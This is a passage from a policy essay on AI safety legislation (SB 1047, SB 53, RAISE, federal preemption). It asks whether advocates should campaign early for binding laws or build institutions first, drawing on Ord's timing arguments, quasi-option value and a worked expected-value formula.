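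Industry's reaction also changed. Anthropic told legislators that it supported SB 53 after considering "lessons learned" from SB 1047, and praised it for avoiding the earlier bill's technical mandates. The trade groups still wanted amendments, but thanked Wiener for the improvements. The Hill reports that SB 53 was better received than SB 1047, which several California Democrats in Congress had criticised. Within a year, the sponsors had regained any goodwill they had lost in Sacramento over SB 1047.

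Legislators' votes changed much less. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, according to California Legislature's *SB 53*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* gives the final Senate vote as 29–8, almost the same as for SB 1047. Both chambers had passed that stricter bill in 2024, so it was the governor's decision that changed in 2025. The roll calls don't show why anyone voted as they did, and the most informative evidence would be Newsom's private discussions with companies and with Wiener.

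Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that its strictness made SB 53 look moderate. Anthropic's letter is consistent with this, since the company recommended SB 53 partly by comparing it with SB 1047. But Newsom said in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he might have signed a disclosure law in 2024 if legislators had sent him one. California would then have had it a year earlier. The documents are fairly good evidence that SB 1047 shaped SB 53, but they don't show that proposing the stricter bill first was the best way to get the later law.

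### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a history similar to California's. Earlier versions of RAISE would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk, required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers. The final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after SB 53 had become law, included none of these provisions. It adopted SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million but gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have done.

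CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect". Once California had shown what a governor would sign and what companies would accept, legislators in other states had a reason to copy the bill. Companies that had already prepared for California's rules could also ask other states not to go further. This is Pierson's coordination effect, through which a compromise in one state can limit what other states attempt.

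Illinois has since gone past that limit. Its SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved in an analysis that runs to June 2026, requires the independent audits that California and New York had dropped. Virginia and Connecticut enacted a different system of independent verification. Connecticut's governor signed his state's broad AI law although a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked him to veto it. None of the newer bills CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan restores the duty to build a shutdown capability, and duties for companies that rent out computing power have also largely disappeared.

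The reappearance of audits is good evidence that a defeated provision can become law later, but not that SB 1047 was the reason. Independent audits are an old idea in finance and engineering, and New York had considered them too. A draft that Illinois legislators had copied from California, or testimony from the same advocates, would be stronger evidence of the bill's influence. CSIS does find that many of the same civil-society groups, some funded by the same foundations, worked on the European rules and the American state bills, and that key state legislators coordinated with each other.

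Comparing states can't settle the question either. California's SB 53 followed the defeat of SB 1047. New York's bill had no defeated predecessor, yet it lost most of the same provisions. Companies might therefore have weakened any bill of this kind, whatever had happened in California. But the fight over SB 1047 had already prepared them to oppose the New York bill, so New York doesn't show what would have happened without that fight.

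### The damage in Washington

Events in federal politics also support Leicht's argument. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay by an AI safety advocate, argues that it was careless to rely on an order from one party's president. The advocate had advised colleagues to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

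The advice is sensible, but a bipartisan law may not have been possible in 2023. Congress passed nothing comparable, so Biden may have had to choose between an executive order and doing nothing. The repeal also left some of the order's effects in place. The testing institute survived under a new name, and CSIS traces the 10^26 threshold in most state bills to Biden's order.

The essay also reports that Republican staff in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the administration's position. Some Republicans have since taken up the subject. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The bill is evidence of interest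 across party lines, but he withdrew it earlier in 2026 and it has not yet passed.

The larger threat to state laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order that created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat some state AI rules as already overridden. None of these executive actions was a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that they cannot cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

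In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder one that mainly requires companies to give notice. The lawsuits may have influenced legislators. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that Colorado had removed important testing requirements.

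SB 1047 can explain only a small part of companies' push for one national AI rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. Only a few concerned catastrophic risks from frontier models. Companies that operate in 50 states would have wanted one national rule even without SB 1047.

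The same caution applies to campaign money. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. Its first public target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored RAISE. Leicht had predicted this kind of organised, well-funded opposition. But Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund similar committees for the cryptocurrency industry in the 2024 elections, so it did not learn the method from fighting SB 1047. Supporters of regulation can raise money too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs AI safeguards.

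### A federal bill based on state laws

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft federal AI law. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

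CSIS finds that the draft's rules for frontier models followed the structure of the state laws. Early state work thus gave Congress a text to copy, but the draft could also have stopped states from improving on their own laws. The FRONTIER Act, the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

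In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. People can object to data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety, so the poll is weak evidence of support for laws like SB 53. But it suggests that industry's money did not keep AI out of the election.

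On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger protections. Three days later the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve much of the states' authority (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). As of early December, Trahan had not released the full text, and CCIA was still arguing for one national standard.

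### What the 2026 incidents explain

The order of events helps separate the effects of early advocacy from those of later shocks. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and Hochul signed RAISE that December, so neither law can have been a response to the incidents of 2026. Earlier campaigns, the experts' report and the general progress of AI are better explanations.

The incidents explain much more of what happened in Washington. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos because the model could find weaknesses in software. According to CSIS, this prompted the Trump White House to consider, for the first time, reviewing models before release. No campaign group had persuaded the administration to consider it in the previous 15 months. The resulting order in June made participation voluntary. The Hugging Face attack came a month later, and in September the White House and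 six technology companies signed an accord, also voluntary, on safety controls.

Illinois is a harder case because, according to CSIS's analysis, it approved SB 315 around the time of the alarm over Mythos. That alarm may have helped keep the audit requirement in the bill. But the idea had been in American frontier AI bills since 2024, so Illinois legislators did not have to invent it in a hurry. To tell how much Mythos mattered, a historian would have to compare the bill's text before and after April and find out which legislators changed their minds.

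The Trump administration's change of attitude also bears on Leicht's exception for people who thought the first window was their only chance. Advocates who believed this in 2023 were wrong, because another window opened less than two years after his essay, and the testing centre and the state laws were ready when it did. But the White House chose voluntary measures even after two serious warnings, which suggests that a second window does not guarantee the binding rules that Leicht hoped would be easier to pass later. Congress could still pass binding rules in 2027. Trahan's minimum standard would let Illinois keep its audits and other states copy them, while a return to the July version could make the modest rules that California accepted after SB 1047's defeat the most that any state may add.

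## Weighing the gains against the constraints

People choosing in 2023 between campaigning for a binding AI law and for a testing institute couldn't know that the White House would become interested in AI safety again in 2026. They had to compare a small chance of a good law soon with assets that might help at an unknown later date, and subtract the harm each campaign could do. People in AI policy still face this choice, and the answer depends heavily on how much time they think they have.

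### Ord's argument about timing

Toby Ord wrote about this problem in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He asked which work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) people should do early and which they should leave until later.

His reason for waiting is nearsightedness. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that a different risk was larger, that commercial researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation instead. Nobody could blame her for not knowing this at the start, but she would have wasted less effort by waiting until the problem was clearer.

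Ord gives four reasons for starting early:

- Course setting: If a field is moving in the wrong direction, people gain more by correcting it sooner.
- Self-improvement: Someone who gets a degree or gains political influence early has more years in which to use it. Organisations can also become more efficient, or less likely to collapse.
- Growth: An hour spent early on persuading people to join a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later. But a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart.
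- Serial depth: Some work has stages that people can only do in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Extra workers at the end can't fully make up for a late start.

Ord is least sure about serial depth, because the examples he found in business involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

He thinks specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work that grows a field or improves its direction could produce ten times as much value. He calls both figures plausible but does not calculate either.

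Ord makes an exception for early research that helps to guide or build the field. Researchers may have to study a risk in detail to find out whether it is real, or to persuade universities to take it seriously, and a movement is hard to hold together on abstractions alone. He values this research mainly for these indirect effects, which fits Dafoe's guess that about 80% of the value lies outside the written product.

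By Ord's reasoning, specific policy work should take up a larger share of the effort now than it did in 2014. He relied then on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the field, which left 25 to 35 years. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away. A field that grows by 10% a year becomes about 17 times as large in 30 years, but only about three times as large in 12. People can also see the problems more clearly as they come closer.

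### Planning for a range of dates

A single median date is a poor basis for a plan. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord warns that ministers who hear how much experts disagree about AI may simply choose the date that suits them. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Other ministers may wait for the experts to agree, but Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI has almost arrived, when governments will only have time for crude responses.

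Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how to plan without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. A book takes about five years to have much influence, counting the time to write it, publish it and reach readers. Ord thinks there is about a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. He once thought there was too little time to write another book, but he now considers that argument much weaker.

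The 80% is slightly generous, because a book that appears in time may still have only a year to influence anyone if transformative AI arrives soon afterwards. The same method works for a programme that trains officials for five or ten years. Ord's median is 12 years away, so a ten-year programme has a slightly better than even chance of finishing in time.

Work that pays off soon also has an advantage because fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each person's direct contribution counts for more. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Considering both, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

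Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for transformative AI that arrives soon. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may be so focused on the next few years that they neglect projects that would help in 2035. A funder who took both points seriously would pay for both work on bills that legislators could pass next year and training for people who will be senior in ten years.

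### Questions that AI might answer later

In 2026 some AI strategy researchers proposed a stricter rule, which they call a just-in-time perspective. They expect AI to make strategy research much cheaper, and they focus on the period before this happens. They say the period ends a month or two after the world can do 100 times as much of this research as today. They guess that this is about five years away, but it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 15. If nobody needs the answer to a question until then, working on it today will add almost nothing to what people can do later with AI's help.

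They would therefore postpone designing laws for a world shared with superintelligent AI agents and deciding how to divide resources in space. They would keep working on decisions that people have to make soon, early choices that will be hard to reverse, and which of society's checks and balances might stop working as AI spreads. They would also do a little work on the postponed questions, in case AI's help comes late.

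Their argument applies much more to texts than to people and institutions. A future AI system might write a better licensing bill in an hour than a team could now write in two years. But it could not give a minister five years' experience of working with the adviser who recommends the bill, or give an inspector powers that no legislature has granted. The researchers partly accept this. They think building coalitions early may be worthwhile, because people may be slow to agree to follow AI's advice.

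Ord agrees that the prospect of AI's help should affect priorities, but he thinks it matters less than the researchers suggest. He imagines a topic with a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on it as people can do now, and a 50% chance that it won't help at all. Work done today keeps less than 1% of its value if AI does help and all of it if AI doesn't, so the chance of AI's help cuts the expected value of working now by only about half.

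The best project on one topic is often more than twice as valuable as the best project on another, so a researcher with an excellent idea for a postponed topic should often still pursue it. If there is a 90% chance that AI will help, the project's value falls to about a tenth, which is a much stronger reason not to pursue it.

Ord also calculates how a whole field should divide its work, assuming that the value of an extra hour on a topic is inversely proportional to the hours already spent on it. If AI has a 50% chance of helping with a topic, that topic should then get half as much work as an equally important one where AI has no chance of helping. If the chance is 90%, the topic should get a tenth as much, which is still more than the just-in-time view seems to allow.

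One of the researchers accepted this arithmetic but thought probabilities above 90% were often reasonable. People before the Industrial Revolution, for example, could safely have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone reached the moon. Ord thinks such confidence is seldom justified for AI. Outsiders may not have access to the best systems, and AI may become good at engineering long before it is good at conceptual questions. People may need an answer years before the decision, so that the idea has time to spread.

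Ord's last reason is particularly important for policy work. Swagel and Kashkari's memo was useful in 2008 because officials had argued about its options months earlier. An excellent AI-written memo that arrived during the panic would have had to persuade people who had never considered the options.

### The advocates' case against waiting

Some campaigners think this caution is a mistake. One is Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. His 2025 series of essays includes *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which summarises the series, he accepts that a new field needs some abstract research but thinks AI governance has largely completed it. He estimates that the field has three researchers for every advocate and considers this ratio backwards.

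Green-Lowe's case rests partly on how long legislation takes. He estimated that even a very popular bill introduced in May 2025 wouldn't produce working regulations until around October 2027. Advocates without that support might need three years to build it, so their rules would not affect companies until about 2030. He also thinks people become good at advocacy only by doing it, just as a doctor can't learn to treat children by writing articles about it.

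He doubts that waiting would make a law fit better. AI is changing faster each year, so people who draft a bill in 2028 will find it even harder to predict what comes next. An imperfect law could also do a lot of good before it goes out of date. It might prevent a pandemic in 2028, even if it is obsolete by 2032.

Green-Lowe also does not think that advocates can avoid opposition by waiting. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and he argues that at least one of them would notice an AI safety bill whenever it appeared. One reader objected that many of these lobbyists work on other subjects, but Green-Lowe's argument only requires a few to be paying attention. He is probably right that companies would oppose binding rules in any year, but the content of a bill also affects how strongly they oppose it, as Wiener found when industry groups treated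 SB 53 more gently than SB 1047.

Green-Lowe also calculates that if a human life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. He estimates that strict regulation would cost industry about $1 billion a year and the government about $60 million. Regulation seems clearly worthwhile on these estimates, but they aren't enough to decide which campaign to run first. A premature campaign that makes a better law less likely, and so raises the chance of the same catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, would do $1 trillion of harm.

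Green-Lowe was raising money for his own organisation when he wrote the series, so he had an interest in shifting funds from research to advocacy. Many researchers have the opposite interest. The disagreement is mainly about whether people will learn enough by waiting to justify the delay, and economists have a way to put a value on what they would learn.

### The value of waiting to learn

Quasi-option value is the expected gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more information arrives. Economists trace the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

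OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government can either keep or turn into farmland. The government knows what the crops would be worth, but not what scientists might find in the forest. In an ordinary comparison, it would estimate the average value of each choice and pick the higher one. This ignores that a government that keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, while one that clears it can't get it back. Part of the value of keeping the forest now is the chance to decide later with better information.

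Suppose legislators could pass an AI licensing law that would be almost impossible to repeal. There is a 50% chance that the law suits the way AI develops, which would be worth 100 points, and a 50% chance that it doesn't, which would do 60 points of harm. Passing it now is worth 20 points on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60).

Legislators could instead wait two years, find out whether the law suits the technology, and pass it only if it does. They would lose two years of protection, so a suitable law would be worth only 80 points. But they would avoid the harmful outcome, so waiting is worth 40 points (0.5 × 80). The quasi-option value is 20 points, the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the best choice available now.

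The advantage of waiting disappears if legislators may lose interest. If there is a 50% chance that they will still be willing to pass the law in two years, waiting is worth 20 points, no more than acting now. The advantage also disappears if they can easily repeal a bad law. If an unsuitable law did only 10 points of harm before they repealed it, passing it now would be worth 45 points, more than the 40 from waiting. Review dates and other adaptive rules therefore make it safer to act early, if someone carries out the reviews.

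Waiting also helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If Ord is right that experts won't agree on when transformative AI will arrive until it is very close, legislators gain little by waiting for a better forecast. They may still learn other things, such as which safety reports companies can reasonably produce.

Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is often false in AI policy. Governments learned how to test unreleased models by setting up institutes to do it, and they will learn how often AI systems cause serious incidents partly by requiring companies to report them. In these cases, quasi-option value is a reason to start with a small, reversible policy rather than do nothing.

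Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions but may not be able to undo the warming if it waits. If legislators postpone a rule on freely available AI models, developers may release models that nobody can recall. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how quickly a decision's effects would fade on their own and how much people could undo if they tried.

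Economists have seldom measured quasi-option value in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, it justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests were worth to other countries. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI laws.

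### Returns to disaster preparedness

Economists have better measurements of the value of preparing for frequent disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties between 1988 and 2004. It counted flood protection, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes as preparedness, and counted payments to people who had already suffered losses as disaster relief.

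When a county's preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was 1% higher, its disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.1% lower. Nationwide, damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, while two cycles of preparedness cost only $670 million. Healy and Malhotra calculated that an extra dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.

The total benefit, including benefits in later cycles, was estimated at about $15 for each dollar spent. This assumes an interest rate of 4% a year and that preparations lose 6% of their effect each year. The total depends heavily on the second assumption. If preparations lost 15% a year, the total would be only about $7. The $15 figure is also an average, so the next dollar will achieve less if governments pay for the most urgent projects first.

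Despite these returns, preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes for the president's party, but when relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. The government responded to these incentives by spending $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters care about disaster relief but not preparedness. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) disagree in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. Most supporters of Donald Trump and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention.

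People can easily favour prevention in a survey, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures to pay for it passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters would reward politicians for prevention but seldom hear about it. Few people find out who strengthened a levee that held, whereas news outlets cover a president who visits a flooded town.

On either explanation, a politician who prepares for a disaster today will probably get little credit, so politicians have less reason to adopt a policy against a future AI disaster than its value to the public warrants. They may have more reason just after an incident, but this can pass quickly. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood defences as their top concern.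 The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large fall.

### A formula for comparing proposals

A simple formula can bring these considerations together. It gives the expected value of an early policy proposal, V, in points:

V = pD + w[a(1 − d)^T − bB] − q(1 − e)K

The letters have these meanings:

- p is the chance that the proposal succeeds, meaning that a government adopts it and it works as intended, and D is its value if it does.
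- w is the chance that another policy window opens later, and T is the number of years until then.
- a is the value of the assets the work leaves behind, and d is the share of that value they lose each year.
- b is the chance of a political backlash, and B is its cost.
- q is the chance that the work produces a rule that doesn't fit, K is the cost of that rule, and e is the share of the cost that people later undo.

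The factor (1 − d)^T accounts for the assets losing value each year. Assets that start at 30 points and lose 15% a year are worth 25.5 points after one year, about 18 after three and about 6 after ten. Both the assets and the backlash are multiplied by w, because neither affects a later law if nobody gets a chance to pass one.

### A binding bill and a testing institute

The inputs below are invented, but they roughly describe the choice that advocates faced in 2023.

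| Input | Binding bill | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Value if it succeeds (D) | 100 | 20 |
| Value of assets (a) | 30 | 40 |
| Yearly loss of assets (d) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chance of backlash (b) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cost of backlash (B) | 50 | 20 |
| Chance of an ill-fitting rule (q) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cost of that rule (K) | 100 | 20 |
| Share of that cost later undone (e) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

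The bill would do five times as much good as the institute if it succeeded, but it is less likely to succeed and more likely to make enemies. For the institute, an "ill-fitting rule" means a badly designed mandate, which is easier for ministers to correct than a law.

With a 60% chance of another window in three years, the bill scores:

V = 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × (30 × 0.85^3 − 0.4 × 50) − 0.05 × 0.7 × 100
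= 10 + 0.6 × (18.42 − 20) − 3.5 ≈ 5.6

The same steps for the institute give:

V = 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × (40 × 0.9^3 − 0.1 × 20) − 0.1 × 0.4 × 20
= 6 + 0.6 × (29.16 − 2) − 0.8 ≈ 21.5

| Later window | Binding bill | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance, in 3 years | 5.6 | 21.5 |
| 60% chance, in 10 years | −2.0 | 12.4 |
| None | 6.5 | 5.2 |

The institute does much better than the bill if another window may open. A long wait hurts both proposals, but it makes the bill worse than doing nothing, because most of the bill's assets are gone after ten years while the backlash does as much harm as before. If there is no later window, the bill does slightly better than the institute. Similarly, Leicht criticizes early campaigns for binding rules but makes one exception, for people who believed the first window was their only chance.

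With these inputs, however, the institute scores higher unless the chance of another window opening later is below about 5%.

Advocates who don't know when the window will open should average the scores for different dates, as Ord's argument implies, instead of choosing one date. If three years and ten years are equally likely, the bill averages 1.8 and the institute 16.9.

With a possible window in three years, the bill also scores higher than the institute if its chance of success is above 26%, rather than the 10% assumed in the table, or if a successful bill is worth more than about 260 points, rather than 100. Green-Lowe would probably say that a law that might prevent a billion deaths deserves far more than 100 points.

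But anyone who raises D should usually raise other inputs too. Many of the assets are valuable because they make a good law more likely later, and a backlash is harmful because it makes one less likely. If a good law is worth 2.6 times as much, the assets and the backlash should also count for about 2.6 times as much. With a window in three years, the bill then scores about 20 and the institute about 48, so the institute is ahead again. A very high estimate of the stakes therefore does not by itself favour the bill.

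### Which inputs have evidence behind them

About 12% of the AI bills introduced in American states in 2025 became law, by the trade group CCIA's count, which gives a rough base rate for the bill's chance of success. Most of those bills would have imposed much less on AI companies than a binding safety bill, so the 10% estimate may be too high. On the other hand, SB 1047 failed only because one governor vetoed it. The 30% estimate for the institute looks low for 2023, when the British and American governments announced institutes within days of each other.

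Any estimate of when a window might open has to rest on a single past cycle. Governments took up AI safety in 2023 and had lost interest by early 2025. Whittlestone illustrates the change with the names of two summits in the same series, the British "AI Safety Summit" and the Paris "AI Action Summit". The White House became interested again in the spring of 2026. This makes three years a reasonable but very uncertain guess for T.

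Healy and Malhotra took their 6% annual rate of lost value from estimates for American manufacturers' equipment. It may not apply to people's knowledge and contacts, which could last much longer or disappear much sooner. The New York Fed's legal memos were still partly useful after 20 years, while the Treasury's estimate of how much money a bank rescue would need was out of date within months. The rates of 10% and 15% in the two cases are guesses between these extremes. Data on how long policy staff stay in their jobs, and how often officials still consult them after they move, would improve these guesses.

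The evidence on whether governments correct bad rules is mixed. Colorado replaced its broad AI law within about two years, and the EU postponed part of the AI Act before that part took effect. But McCray and colleagues found that American agencies seldom plan for such corrections. A drafter could reasonably set e anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, depending on the legislature and on how many companies would have invested in complying.

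The values of D, K, a and B are almost entirely matters of judgement. The return of $15 on disaster preparedness suggests that preparation can be worth far more than it costs, but economists can measure disaster damage because counties have floods and storms often, and nobody has comparable data on how much harm an AI law prevents. The harm from backlash is just as uncertain, since nobody can observe how companies and legislators would have behaved in 2025 if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047.

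Such a calculation is therefore most useful for finding out why people disagree. Two colleagues who prefer different campaigns can each fill in the table. They may find that they agree about the value of the law but disagree sharply about whether another opportunity will arise, and then look for evidence on that question.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats backlash as permanent, but opponents may lose interest, retire or change their minds. If the backlash to the bill faded by 15% a year, the same rate as its assets, the bill's score with a ten-year wait would rise from −2.0 to 7.7. Backlash can also grow, because companies that set up a political fund to fight one bill may keep adding money to the fund.

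The score should count only the backlash that the early bill adds. If Green-Lowe is right that companies would have organised against any serious bill, whenever it came, the early bill adds none. Setting b to zero raises the bill's score to 17.6 with a three-year wait and 10.0 with a ten-year wait. The institute still scores higher, but only by about four points with the shorter wait and two with the longer one. The same rule applies to assets, since a trained official is worth less if another programme would have trained her anyway.

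The formula also adds up assets as if the value of each didn't depend on the others. A research group may understand data centres but know nobody in government, while a lobbying group knows every committee chair but can't answer technical questions. Each might be worth 5 points alone, but the two together might be worth 40. A funder who scored them separately might reject both, even though funding both would be an excellent investment. The formula can also overvalue an asset, since a tenth research group that writes about the same subject for the same officials may add almost nothing.

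The two campaigns can also affect each other. An institute's tests might give legislators the evidence they need to pass a binding bill, but a fight over the bill could make companies less willing to share their models with the institute. Advocates who plan to do both need to estimate these effects, and they may do better to build the institute first.

Finally, the formula assumes that assets shrink gradually, but they can also disappear suddenly. Green-Lowe warned donors in 2025 that his organisation would have to close unless it received more money within 30 days. He added that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to gain influence. So a group that expects to need its contacts in three years also needs enough money to survive until then.
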